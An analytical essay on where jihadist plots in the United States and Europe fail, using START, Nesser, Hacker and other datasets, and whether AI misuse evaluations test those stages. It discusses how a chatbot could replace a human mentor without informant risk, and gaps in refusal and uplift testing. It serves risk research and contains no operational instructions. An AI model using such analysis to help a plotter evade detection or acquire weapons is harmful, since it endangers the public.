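# Where Terrorist Plots Fail, and Whether Tests of AI Misuse Measure the Right Stages

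## The stages of a plot and what an AI misuse evaluation tests

A terrorist plot is a plan by one or more people to commit violence for a political, religious or ideological cause, and their preparations for it. Most known plots never produce the intended attack. Police and informants stop many, others collapse because the plotters make mistakes, and some plotters change their minds. Terrorism researchers record these plots as well as completed attacks, because successful attacks alone don't show what attackers hoped to do or where their abilities fell short.

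An AI misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers run these evaluations, often before a company releases a new model. Many cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. A chatbot will make attacks more likely to succeed mainly if it helps at the points where plots would otherwise have stopped. Records of past plots are the best available evidence of where those points are.

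### How plots end

The vocabulary here comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, which built a database of jihadist plots against the United States and selected allies between 1993 and 2017. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) sorts the outcomes with four labels:

- In a *completed* plot, the plotters carried out their intended actions to the final step, whether or not those actions had the physical effect they wanted.
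- A *successful* plot achieved the violent act the plotters had planned, regardless of how many people died or what followed.
- A *failed* plot came to nothing because of something the plotters did themselves: they made a mechanical mistake or changed their intention.
- A *foiled* plot came to nothing because somebody else intervened, whether police, an informant, a relative, a friend or a member of the public.

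One plot can carry several of these labels. For example, a man might plant two devices. If the first does not go off because he made a mistake, and a passer-by spots the second in time to raise the alarm, his plot is completed, failed and foiled. Real plots can also have mixed outcomes, which is why START counts 15 of its 121 American plots as complete successes and another ten as partial successes.

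*American jihadi terrorism* (2016) groups failed and foiled plots together as "unsuccessful" and compares them with homicides. That works for comparing attacks that killed with attacks that didn't. It is less useful for thinking about AI, because it combines plotters who botched a device with plotters whose relatives called the police, and better instructions might have helped only the first group. START's category of failure has a similar but smaller problem, since it includes both incompetent plotters and those who changed their minds.

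When police arrest someone who has so far only talked, nobody learns whether that person could have built a weapon. Statisticians call this a censored observation because the record stops before the outcome is known. The database also has gaps, because START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* draws only on public sources, such as news reports and statements from prosecutors and the FBI. START acknowledges that these may omit what only intelligence agencies know.

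### Five stages, and the everyday words for them

START also records how far each plot got, using five stages: communicating the intent, acquiring capability, practicing and training, laying out a plan (a specific target and method), and implementation, which START describes as the "out the door" phase. For each plot, it records both the stage at which somebody discovered it and the stage it had reached when it ended. These can be far apart because police who learn of a plot early sometimes let it continue while they gather evidence.

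Discussions of weapons and attacks more often use the words procurement, testing, staging (getting people and weapons into position) and delivery. The two vocabularies only partly overlap.

| START's stage | Everyday word | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the intent | None | Talk comes before any of the practical work |
| Acquiring capability | Procurement | Good for weapons and materials, though "capability" could also mean skills or accomplices |
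| Practice and training | Testing | Loose: rehearsals by people and trials of a device would both fall here |
| Plan laid out | None | A decision about target and method, not a physical step |
| Implementation | Staging and delivery | Poor: START has no separate code for staging |

These data therefore don't show how many plotters moved into position and then stopped. The order of the stages can also vary. START notes that plotters sometimes choose a target and method before they try to acquire anything, so a plot that ended with its "plan laid out" may have involved no weapon.

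START's list has no separate stage for know-how. A plotter might gain it while acquiring capability or practicing, or have it from the beginning. But models of biological attack usually list knowledge separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to getting past screening and surveillance, and names the main barrier at each. Information is the main barrier only at the first stage. At the others, it is physical access, hands-on skill or the institutions that monitor for such activity.

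### The binding constraint

A plot has to get through every stage, so the hardest one limits how much a plotter gains from getting better at the others.

Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no data at all. A plotter has a 0.8 chance of having the necessary know-how, a 0.6 chance of getting the materials, a 0.2 chance of staying undetected, and a 0.5 chance that the attack works once launched. The chance of getting through everything is the product:

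0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.048

Out of a thousand such plots, 48 would succeed. If a new source of advice made the plotter's know-how, already the strong point, perfect, the 0.8 would become 1 and the overall chance of success would rise to 0.06. It would rise more, to 0.072, if know-how stayed at 0.8 and the chance of staying undetected, the weak point, rose only from 0.2 to 0.3.

This is because the product grows in the same proportion as whichever number changes. Raising know-how from 0.8 to 1 would increase the plot's chance of success by only a quarter, while raising the chance of staying undetected could in principle increase it fivefold. Detection is therefore the *binding constraint* in this example, the stage whose easing would most raise the chance that the plot succeeds.

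The binding constraint can differ between plotters. If a novice's chance of having the know-how is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the overall chance drops to 0.006. Perfect know-how would then multiply that chance by ten, twice as much as perfect secrecy would. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons arises because people have different plotters in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mostly make skilled attackers more efficient or enable people who know very little.

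Anterola and colleagues argue that the physical and hands-on stages are what limit biological weapons plots. Large gains in information may therefore change the real risk very little unless those stages also become easier. They consider this reassurance temporary, because laboratory automation and biological design software are already making those stages easier.

The product also leaves out how many people try. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number or rate of attempts by the chance of success and the harm each success does, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) does the same. A tool that persuaded twice as many people to try would double the expected harm even if it didn't change any plotter's chance of success.

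### Why the stages are not independent

Multiplying the numbers is valid provided each one is the chance of passing a stage *given* that the plotter has passed the earlier ones. But the example above changed one number and assumed the others would stay the same, which is often not true in real plots.

The clearest link is between getting help and getting caught. A plotter who needs advice or materials usually has to ask someone, who may be an informant or may go to the police. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI changes this. A human mentor can answer questions that a manual can't, but every conversation with a mentor risks exposure. A chatbot adapts its advice to the plotter without involving another person. If they are right, AI could improve both a plotter's know-how and the odds of staying undetected. In the invented example, perfect know-how combined with a 0.3 chance of staying undetected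 gives 0.09, nearly double the starting figure.

That argument has limits. Companies that run chatbots can monitor what users type, so these conversations may not be private. Advice can also increase a plotter's risk of exposure. If he learns that something more ambitious is possible, he may look for materials he would otherwise have left alone.

Skill also carries over between stages. Anterola and colleagues point out that a team that completes one difficult piece of laboratory work is more likely to complete the next, because the same skilled people do both. Multiplying average success rates from unrelated groups of people would therefore make the full sequence of stages look harder than it is for a competent team.

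A tool can also raise a plot's chance of success by helping a little at every stage. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for biology, discusses a mathematical argument that Sandberg and Nelson made in 2020. They argued that, under certain assumptions about how attackers and attacks are distributed, making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. In the invented example, raising each of the four chances by a tenth of its value increases the product from 0.048 to about 0.070, almost as much as the gain from easing detection alone. Because each stage would change only slightly, a test of any one of them might well find nothing alarming.

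Finally, some stages can be passed in more than one way. If a plotter has two independent ways past a stage, each with a 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that includes only one route at such a stage will understate the risk. How much a second route helps a real plotter again depends on detection, since each new attempt may be another chance to be noticed.

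### Know-how that instructions don't carry

So far "know-how" has meant both knowledge that can be written down and *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions convey poorly. A baker can publish a bread recipe, but someone following it may still need practice to tell by touch when the dough is ready.

The distinction matters for AI because language models mostly supply knowledge that people have written down. How much tacit knowledge they can also supply is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current systems can supply some kinds, for instance by helping a user work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong, and notes that models that process video and sound can give tailored advice in real time. Kempkey and colleagues argue that open AI tools alone do not supply another kind, the operational knowledge that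 fighters gain by using weapons in war zones.

The usual measure of an AI model's help is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) uses this definition, but others use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also uses a different baseline, comparing a novice's abilities with what the tools of 2021 would have allowed, which is an easier standard to beat than today's internet.

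Even with an agreed definition of uplift, uplift on a task is different from uplift in the chance of an attack. A model that doubled someone's score on a know-how test would double their chance of success only if the score was proportional to their chance of passing the know-how stage and nothing else changed.

### Four kinds of evaluation

The industry's classification, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, separates tests of the model from tests of what people can do with it. Four kinds of test matter most for comparison with real plots.

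In a *knowledge test*, evaluators ask the model questions and score its answers. In a *planning exercise*, people play the attacker on paper, typically some with a model and some without, and experts grade their plans. In a *laboratory trial*, one group uses a model and the internet, another uses only the internet, and researchers compare how far each gets with harmless lab work. In a *refusal test*, evaluators send the model requests that a would-be attacker might make and count how often it declines.

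The first three are capability evaluations, which test what a model knows or can do, or what a person can do with its help. Refusal is separate from capability, because a model may know a great deal and decline to share it, or answer every question and offer little of use. The Frontier Model Forum therefore distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, before developers add safeguards, from tests of how well the safeguards work.

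Laboratory trials come closest to the physical work of a plot. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common biological procedure, some using ChatGPT and the internet and others using only the internet. Researchers choose harmless procedures like this because a trial of real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. But a harmless procedure in an equipped laboratory doesn't test whether people could avoid informants or find a supplier who would keep quiet.

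In biology, Anterola and colleagues find that most existing efforts measure the first stage, gathering information, and parts of one laboratory stage, while the field has no agreed AI-specific tests for preparing a weapon or delivering it. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum lists evaluations for acquiring materials, building a weapon and releasing it, but these test only whether a model can provide knowledge about each step. A model could score well on questions about procurement without making it easier for a particular person to obtain materials and avoid arrest.

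Whether that gap matters depends on where real attackers failed. They may have lacked know-how, or they may have had it but failed to get the materials, attracted police attention, or botched the attack. It also depends on whether the evaluations test the stages where those failures happened.

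## Jihadist plots in the United States, 1993 to 2017

Crenshaw and LaFree (2017) pointed out at a Stanford seminar that most terrorism databases contain only attacks that took place. START's database of 121 American plots also includes plots that failed. Martha Crenshaw of Stanford built it with Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School and Margaret Wilson of Imperial College London. It begins with the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993.

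"Jihadist" here means someone who treats violence as a religious duty in defence of Islam, as followers of al-Qaeda and Islamic State do. Few of these plotters were foreign operatives. START found that 82% of the plotters lived in the United States and that two-thirds of the plots involved only one person.

### How the 121 plots ended

Fifteen plots succeeded completely. Police, informants or members of the public foiled 82% of the plots in whole or in part, and 16 plots involved some failure by the plotters themselves. These groups overlap, so it helps to separate them:

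| Outcome | Plots |
|---|---|
| Foiled only | 83 |
| Successful only | 15 |
| Partly failed, partly foiled | 7 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Elements of all three | 2 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |

The 83 comes from subtracting START's other figures from 121.

Only six plots, or 5%, collapsed entirely because of something the plotters did, including any in which they changed their minds. Most of the plotters never got far enough to find out whether their plans would work, so the low figure doesn't show that American plotters rarely lacked technical skill or that better instructions would have rescued very few plots.

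### How far the plots had got

START had enough information on 114 plots to compare the stage at which each plot was discovered with the stage it finally reached. In the table below, the rows show the stage of discovery and the columns show the final stage.

| When somebody discovered it | Ended at intent | Ended while acquiring capability | Ended in practice and training | Ended with plan laid out | Reached implementation | Total |
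|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At communication of intent | 13 | 21 | 1 | 14 | 12 | **61** |
| While acquiring capability | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | **13** |
| During practice and training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Once the plan was laid out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | **6** |
| At implementation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| After the fact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **3** |
| **All plots** | **14** | **30** | **2** | **26** | **42** | **114** |

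The first row is the most important because it covers 61 plots, more than half of the total, that were discovered when the plotters had only communicated their intent. Thirteen of those ended at that stage, and another 21 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire weapons or other means. Fourteen continued until there was a definite plan, which START thinks was probably because investigators wanted enough evidence to prosecute.

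The implementation column includes 42 plots, but the authorities had known about 12 of them since the plotters first communicated their intent. Most of the 12 were police stings, in which officers or informants pose as accomplices or suppliers. Undercover officers handed over weapons that could not work, then waited for the plotter to collect them or to try to set off what he believed was a bomb.

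That leaves 30 plots that reached implementation without anyone discovering them earlier. None of the 20 plots discovered at one of the three middle stages reached implementation. In these data, discovering a plot early almost always stopped it, but suspecting a person early did not reliably prevent an attack. The FBI had investigated the Pulse nightclub gunman years before he killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016.

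### What exposed them

START also records what mainly foiled each plot. Surveillance accounts for 36.2%, informants for 28.7%, community tip-offs for 13.8% and intervention in the field for 12.8%. Separate investigations make up 4.2%, family tip-offs 3.2% and other causes 1.1%. (The percentages fit a base of 94 plots, so START apparently could not classify about five of the foiled ones.)

By contrast, *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), from a later START project, found that surveillance rarely brought a plot to light. It covered American extremist plots of all ideologies from 1990 to 2021. Community members alerted police to nearly a third of the foiled violent plots. Informants and undercover agents accounted for nearly a quarter of the foiled plots meant to cause mass casualties.

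The range of ideologies may explain some of this, but the two projects also measured different things. Jensen and colleagues recorded how police first became aware of a plot, while the earlier brief recorded what mainly foiled it. The two measures can give different results for the same plot. The investigation of a plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey began in January 2006, when a shop employee copying a customer's video to DVD saw men firing what he took for automatic rifles. He told the police, and the FBI then placed two informants among the men.

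Fort Dix is one of the cases that Dahl (2011) describes in detail in *The Plots that Failed*. Dahl collected 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010, about 72% of them inspired by radical Islamism. Outsiders thwarted 128 of the plots, 15 failed when the plotters attempted them, and the plotters called off nine. In the other 24, the cause of failure was unknown or disputed.

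Most of the execution failures happened overseas. Of the 103 plots planned or targeted mainly within the United States, outsiders thwarted 89, eight failed for unknown reasons, and the plotters botched or abandoned only six. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89. Wiretaps and internet monitoring helped stop 11.

Dahl's figures support the same conclusion as START's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Dahl worked on both projects and they cover many of the same years. Dahl also studied only unsuccessful plots and acknowledges that this is a limitation, since informants may have been present in some successful plots too, and data on unsuccessful plots can't show how often.

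### Plotters who dealt with nobody

START classes only 14% of the plots as the work of true "lone wolves", people who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face dealings with conspirators or anyone they took for a fellow believer. Of the plots by lone wolves or possible lone wolves, 63.2% had some success, compared with about a fifth of all 121 plots.

Part of this gap comes from the definition of a lone wolf, which excludes anyone who has dealt face to face with someone he believes is a fellow jihadist. A man who plans alone for months and then meets an undercover officer posing as one no longer counts as a lone wolf by the time he is arrested. The definition removes some foiled solitary plotters from the lone-wolf group, which raises the success rate of those who remain.

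Another dataset gives some support to the idea that contact with other people exposes a plot. *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 140 jihadist attacks and plots from 1994 to 1 January 2025. Over the last 20 years of that period, 4 of the 23 plots involving direct contact with a foreign terrorist organisation became attacks, compared with 43 of the 106 without such contact. CSIS thinks contact with known terrorists probably makes detection more likely.

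Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot can replace a human mentor without the risk that the mentor is an informant. The American data fit their premise that human helpers are dangerous to a plotter. But the data can't show whether a chatbot could replace a mentor without that risk, because nearly all these plots came before capable chatbots existed.

### What an early arrest hides

When police arrest a plotter who is still looking for materials, nobody learns whether his device would have worked, so his case is a censored observation. Many such cases can make technical failure look much rarer than it would have been without the arrests.

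Suppose 100 people set out to build a weapon, and 90 of them are incapable of it. Police arrest 80 of the 100, regardless of skill, before anyone finishes. Of the 20 they miss, 18 fail and two succeed. The record would then contain 80 foiled plots, 18 technical failures and two successes. Dividing 18 by 100 would make technical failure seem fairly uncommon, even though 90 of the 100 plotters could not have built the weapon.

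This problem affects most of START's table. Seventy-two of the 114 plots ended before implementation, and most of the 12 early-discovered plots that reached it involved fake weapons. Only about 30 plots, then, clearly tested what the plotters could do for themselves. Sixteen failures out of 121 plots is a rate of 13%. If all 16 were among those 30 plots, the failure rate would be about half. The real rate is probably between the two, because some of the 16 may have failed earlier, and START's brief doesn't break down failures by stage.

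Figures from Jensen and colleagues allow a similar calculation with more cases, though they cover all ideologies together. Among plots intended to kill or injure at least four people, police foiled 63.8% during planning, another 8.3% failed, and in 27.9% the attackers managed to use a weapon. Only 9.1% of the plots killed or injured four or more people, so about three-quarters of those that police did not foil during planning fell short of that number. Lack of skill may be one reason, but a quick police response or luck could also account for some of them.

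Applying either rate to the plotters whom police arrested early would be a mistake, because police don't arrest people at random. Someone who announces his plans to strangers may be careless about other things too. *American jihadi terrorism*, which covers 1990 to 2014, found reasons to doubt that unsuccessful plotters and killers were alike. For example, 38% of the unsuccessful plotters had a known arrest record, compared with 20% of the killers. The paper suggests that the unsuccessful plotters may have lacked skill or resources, but also that the FBI changed which people it investigated after 2001.

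Censoring also affects what the data can show about acquiring weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that plots in which someone acquired a weapon were almost ten times as likely to succeed. A plotter whom police arrest in his second week has neither a weapon nor a successful attack, even if he could have obtained a weapon by his tenth. Some of the association therefore exists only because some plotters had more time than others, and it does not by itself show that acquisition is the binding constraint.

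Policing affects even the length of plots, because arrests cut them short. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots between September 2001 and June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attack or an attempt. From the 30 with adequate dates, Kaplan estimated that plots lasted an average of 270 days before an attack or an arrest, whichever came first. Plotters may have needed much longer than that to prepare.

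Kaplan also leaves out plots that fizzle out on their own. This problem goes beyond censoring, because people who tried to follow instructions, couldn't, gave up and told nobody will probably never appear in a court record or a newspaper. Any dataset built from arrests and attacks will miss most of these people, yet they are the ones whom better advice might have helped. Dahl found nine abandoned plots but noted that such plots may seem rare only because people rarely hear about them.

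### Stings and the entrapment argument

Stings create a further difficulty at the acquisition stage because the police are the supplier. A plotter who receives a fake bomb from an undercover officer appears to have acquired the means of attack and can go on to reach implementation, even though he has not had to find a real seller or build anything. START's table includes such plots among the 42 that got furthest. Dahl does not count them as attempts, which is one reason the two sets of figures do not match exactly.

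The error can also go the other way, because a plotter who accepts an informant's offer may have been able to find a real supplier, and the sting stops him before he tries. In the Fort Dix case, the FBI watched the group for 15 months and arrested its members after two of them tried to buy machine guns from an informant. A court convicted five of the six of conspiring to kill military personnel. Nobody knows whether the two men could have bought machine guns from anyone else.

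The timing of arrests also depends on what prosecutors need. Dahl explains that in the first years after September 11, 2001, the authorities tended to make arrests as soon as they could, and some of the resulting cases were weak. In the Fort Dix case they waited, and Dahl concludes that it can be useful to let a plot develop at least until the suspects try to get weapons. Some of the 30 plots that START counts as ending during acquisition may therefore have ended at that stage because that was when the FBI had the evidence it wanted.

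Civil rights groups have asked whether police largely manufactured some of these plots during stings. *American jihadi terrorism* found that informants were involved in more than 64% of the unsuccessful plots and undercover agents in 42%. It describes a 20-year-old college student who was arrested in 2014 on his way to join fighters in Syria and had earlier discussed bombing the Los Angeles subway. He said he did not remember any subway plot and would never have tried to travel without an informant's encouragement.

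Critics say that the use of informants and undercover agents falls disproportionately on religious and ethnic minorities. Jensen and colleagues found that informants or undercover agents helped foil 316 plots, of which 41.8% were jihadist and fewer than a quarter involved anti-government or white supremacist plotters. They consider this some support for the critics.

The government replies that a sting gives people who already want to commit violence an opportunity to show it. In American law, entrapment means that officials induced someone to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. In the student's case, prosecutors could point to his social media posts from before the informant became involved. As of 2016, when *American jihadi terrorism* appeared, entrapment defences had failed in terrorism cases.

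But the courts were deciding whether these defendants were willing to carry out an attack, not whether they could. A man can sincerely want to blow up a building and have no idea how to do it. A sting provides good evidence about his willingness but almost none about his ability, because the officers do the difficult part for him.

### Bombs and guns

Almost half of START's American plots involved explosives, and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults among the successful ones. *American jihadi terrorism* found that would-be attackers chose bombs in 67% of unsuccessful plots, but attackers used them in only 8% of deadly attacks. The 8% figure excludes the Washington-area sniper killings of 2002, which would otherwise dominate the results. There were too few deadly attacks to test whether this difference in weapons was statistically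 significant, but the same contrast appears in START's separate data.

Bomb plots may fail more often than gun plots because they require more preparation, which gives the plotter more chances to make a mistake. Jensen and colleagues instead emphasise that long preparation gives police and neighbours more time to notice, whereas many Americans already own guns or can buy them legally. Stings must also account for some of the gap, because some of the "bombs" in the foiled plots were police props. These data can't separate the three explanations.

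The contrast matters for AI whichever explanation is right. The attackers who killed people mostly used weapons that require little instruction, so a knowledgeable chatbot would have added relatively little to their technical preparation. It could have helped the bomb plotters more, but police stopped many of them before anyone could see whether they lacked the knowledge they needed.

### Were the plotters incompetent?

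The political scientist John Mueller argues that most people who plotted against the United States after 2001 were incompetent amateurs. In his view, the internet sometimes made plotting easier but was hardly ever necessary, and the plotters' clumsy use of it often helped the police.

The attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010 is a good case for Mueller, because the authorities had not detected the plot and so did not stop it before the attacker could try his bomb. He had trained with bomb makers in Pakistan, yet the device failed, and investigators called it "amateurish". A T-shirt vendor noticed the vehicle and alerted the police. But amateurs did not always fail. The Boston Marathon bombers, who killed three people in 2013, said they had learned from an online al-Qaeda magazine.

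"Incompetent" could mean that plotters were bad at keeping secrets or that they were bad at making weapons. START's 61 plots discovered at the first stage are strong evidence that many were bad at keeping secrets. The evidence that they were bad at making weapons is much thinner, since so few had to make one without police help. The distinction matters because a chatbot's technical advice would not have helped a plotter who had already confided in an informant, but it might have helped a technically inept plotter a great deal if he had kept quiet.

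### After 2017

Newer data suggest that outsiders continued to stop many jihadist plots, although the share varies by source. CSIS counted 27 attacks and 46 disrupted plots between 2013 and 2019, so 63% were disrupted. From 2020 to New Year's Day 2025 it counted eight attacks and ten disrupted plots, or 56% disrupted. The later period has only 18 cases, so the difference means little. Neither figure is directly comparable with START's 82%, which includes partly foiled plots. CSIS has since refined its coding rules, and it warns in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that users may not be able to reproduce its earlier figures.

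The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which monitors extremism, found higher rates of disruption among plots inspired by Islamic State. Its report *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026) says the authorities disrupted all eight such plots in 2024 and five of seven in 2025. The other two ended in attacks. In the deadlier one, on New Year's Day 2025 in New Orleans, the attacker drove a truck into a crowd and also tried to use explosives. The truck caused all 14 deaths, which fits the older pattern of simple methods causing most deaths. Another ISD report, *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), counts six Islamic State incidents in 2025 instead of seven, which shows how much these small totals depend on how incidents are coded.

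*How Islamist Terror Threats Have Evolved Since 9/11*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), lists five incidents in 2026 up to September 8, and in four of them the attackers launched an attack. One of the four attacks was a technical failure, in which two men allegedly threw homemade bombs at a demonstration in New York and the bombs did not detonate. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the ADL uses a broader definition than START, including attackers with apparent sympathies for Iran or Hezbollah. Its list for 2025 also omits at least one disrupted plot that ISD counted. Still, the high interception rate of earlier years may not last.

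None of these newer counts shows how far the disrupted plots had got. START has a newer database, and Kane's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (2026) describes 2,976 events in it from 2023 to 2025, including terrorism, hate crimes, and school and workplace violence. But START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) lists no variable for the stage a plot reached or the stage at which somebody discovered it. The database codes each event only as foiled, failed or successful, so researchers can't use it to update the 114-plot table.

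## Jihadist plots in Western Europe

Petter Nesser, a political scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), began keeping a chronology of jihadist plots in Western Europe in 2003. It covers plots from 1994 onward, starting a year later than START's American data. Nesser (2024) presents the resulting dataset in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*.

### What counts as a plot

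Nesser includes every attack. A plot that never became an attack has to pass three tests, which he explained in a 2019 keynote published by the University of Oslo:

- There is sound evidence that the plotters had a jihadist intention.
- They had a specific target, or the authorities clearly stated that an attack was in the making.
- They had taken material steps, such as getting guns, making bombs or filming a target.

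Nesser then grades each case by how good the evidence is. In category 1, the perpetrator, the target and the preparations are all well documented. In category 2, two of the three are. Category 3 cases are uncertain on all three, and he leaves them out of his analysis. Hurst Publishers' *Islamist Terrorism in Europe Appendix* (2015), which accompanies his book, puts a Belgian case from 1996 in category 3, even though it involved a car full of explosives. Police stopped the car at a routine check, and the two gang members inside shot at them and escaped.

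Nesser uses "foiled" more broadly than START does. He counts a plot as launched once the attackers physically try to hurt the target, and as foiled if it ends before that for any reason. Most foiled plots ended because security services intervened, but some ended because the plotters made mistakes or changed their minds.

### What a count of attacks leaves out

In Nesser's dataset, 58.2% of plots never led to a launched attack, so counting only launched attacks would miss them.

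START's figure for the United States, 82%, is much higher, partly because the definitions differ. Nesser would count some of the partly foiled plots as attacks and would probably exclude the 14 plots that never got past talk. If all 14 were among the 83 purely foiled plots, the comparable American share would be about 64%, or 69 of 107 plots.

Nesser also found that terrorist networks kept planning big attacks, but the authorities foiled them, so the launched attacks alone suggest a drift towards small attacks by individuals. In 2018, Dutch police arrested seven people over a plan to attack a public event with automatic weapons, grenades and explosives while a car bomb went off elsewhere. A database of attacks has no entry for that plan, or for the 2006 plot to bring down several transatlantic airliners. Nesser thinks the airliner plot could have killed more people than all the jihadist attacks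 in Europe since the 1990s.

Groups seem to be much easier to detect than individuals. In his University of Oslo keynote, Nesser cites a 2016 FFI study in which individuals went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%.

The authorities stopped plots involving foreign fighters, people who had gone abroad to fight, more often than other plots, even though these plotters were the most likely to have practical skill. Nesser counted 81 plots by Islamic State followers between 2014 and 2017, 39 of which became attacks. Foreign fighters took part in 20 of the 81 plots but only six of the 39 attacks, so 70% of the plots with a foreign fighter were foiled, compared with 46% of the others. The numbers are small, but they fit the American finding that plotters in contact with a foreign terrorist organisation were less likely to reach an attack.

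Interception is only one reason why attacks look smaller than plots. *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* (Hemmingby, 2017) covers 246 European plots and attacks from 1994 to 2016. Plotters considered causing mass casualties in 87.0% of the well-documented plots, but attackers aimed for them in only 54.3% of launched attacks. Hemmingby agrees that groups run a higher risk of detection, but also thinks that groups begin with ambitious ideas and scale them down as they plan. A plot that police stop in its first month may therefore look more ambitious than the attack it would have become.

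Eight large attacks caused 523 of the 555 deaths in Hemmingby's data, and seven of the eight had links to established networks.

### How missing plots distort research

Thomas Hegghammer, who also studies foiled plots, uses the term *plot attrition* for the tendency of plots to derail, whether because of police or for other reasons. It matters for research because political scientists usually measure terrorism by counting attacks, then test whether things like poverty or migration predict the count. But the number of attacks depends on two things:

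attacks = plots × (1 − attrition rate)

Counting only attacks distorts comparisons between countries, because countries foil different shares of their plots. According to Nesser's University of Oslo keynote, the British foil 74% of plots and the French 41%. At those rates, 100 plots in each country would lead to 26 attacks in Britain and 59 in France. Someone counting only attacks would conclude that France faced more than twice the threat, and might blame the way France integrates immigrants. Nesser says that France looks much less special once foiled plots are included.

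Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that common research designs can give different results for European jihadism depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. Adjusting for the capability of a state's security services did not solve the problem. One possible reason is that attrition also depends on the plotters, since the same police force will foil more plots in a country where plotters work in groups. Hegghammer and Ketchley accept that plot data have limitations, but consider them more complete than attack data.

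Because some plots are foiled, the number of attacks can mislead people about trends too. Nesser, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counted more jihadist plots in Europe in 2018, foiled and launched together, than in any year before 2015. But attacks fell by about half that year, which led many to think the threat was disappearing.

### Teenagers and knives

Erik Hacker, a researcher at the Austrian think tank SCENOR, published the most detailed recent figures in a 2025 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the Combating Terrorism Center's journal. He recorded 73 foiled plots and 21 attacks in the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland between January 2022 and March 2025. Lone individuals carried out all 21 attacks, but about four in ten of the foiled plots involved plans for more than one attacker, so Nesser's second finding still seems to hold.

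Sixteen of the 21 attacks were stabbings. The weapons in the foiled plots were far more varied:

| Intended weapon | Foiled plots involving minors | Foiled plots by adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Improvised explosives | 20.5% | 32.1% |
| Firearms | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Vehicles | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Improvised incendiary devices | 2.6% | None |
| Chemical weapons | None | 1.8% |
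| Unknown | 20.5% | 14.3% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the authorities foiled each type of plot. The percentages fit totals of 39 and 56 weapons, apparently because some plotters considered more than one. Those totals give 22 foiled knife plots and 26 foiled bomb plots. Adding the 16 stabbings gives 38 knife plots, of which the authorities foiled 58%. Even if all five of the other attacks had been bombings, the authorities would have foiled 26 of 31 bomb plots, or 84%. Bomb plots would still have the higher rate if all 16 unknown weapons in the foiled plots were knives, because the share of knife plots foiled would rise only to 70%.

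But some of the bombs and guns may never have existed. Hacker attributes the contrast to wishful thinking by people who were still planning. Early arrests make this hard to check, as they do in the American data.

The authorities stopped 30 of the 31 plots involving someone under 18, compared with 43 of the 63 involving only adults. Hacker thinks minors are worse at secrecy, partly because they ask for advice online about targets and weapons. Online trails led the authorities to 70% of the foiled plots involving minors and 41.9% of those involving only adults.

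That second comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody outside the investigations knows what exposed eight of the minors' plots and 21 of the adults'. Where the lead is known, it came from online activity in 21 of the minors' 22 plots and 18 of the adults' 22. Even these shares are probably too high, because in Hacker's experience officials readily disclose leads from social media but tend to withhold more sensitive sources.

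Figures for 2025 show the same simple methods. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency, gives these totals for jihadist attacks:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foiled | 9 | 18 | 15 |

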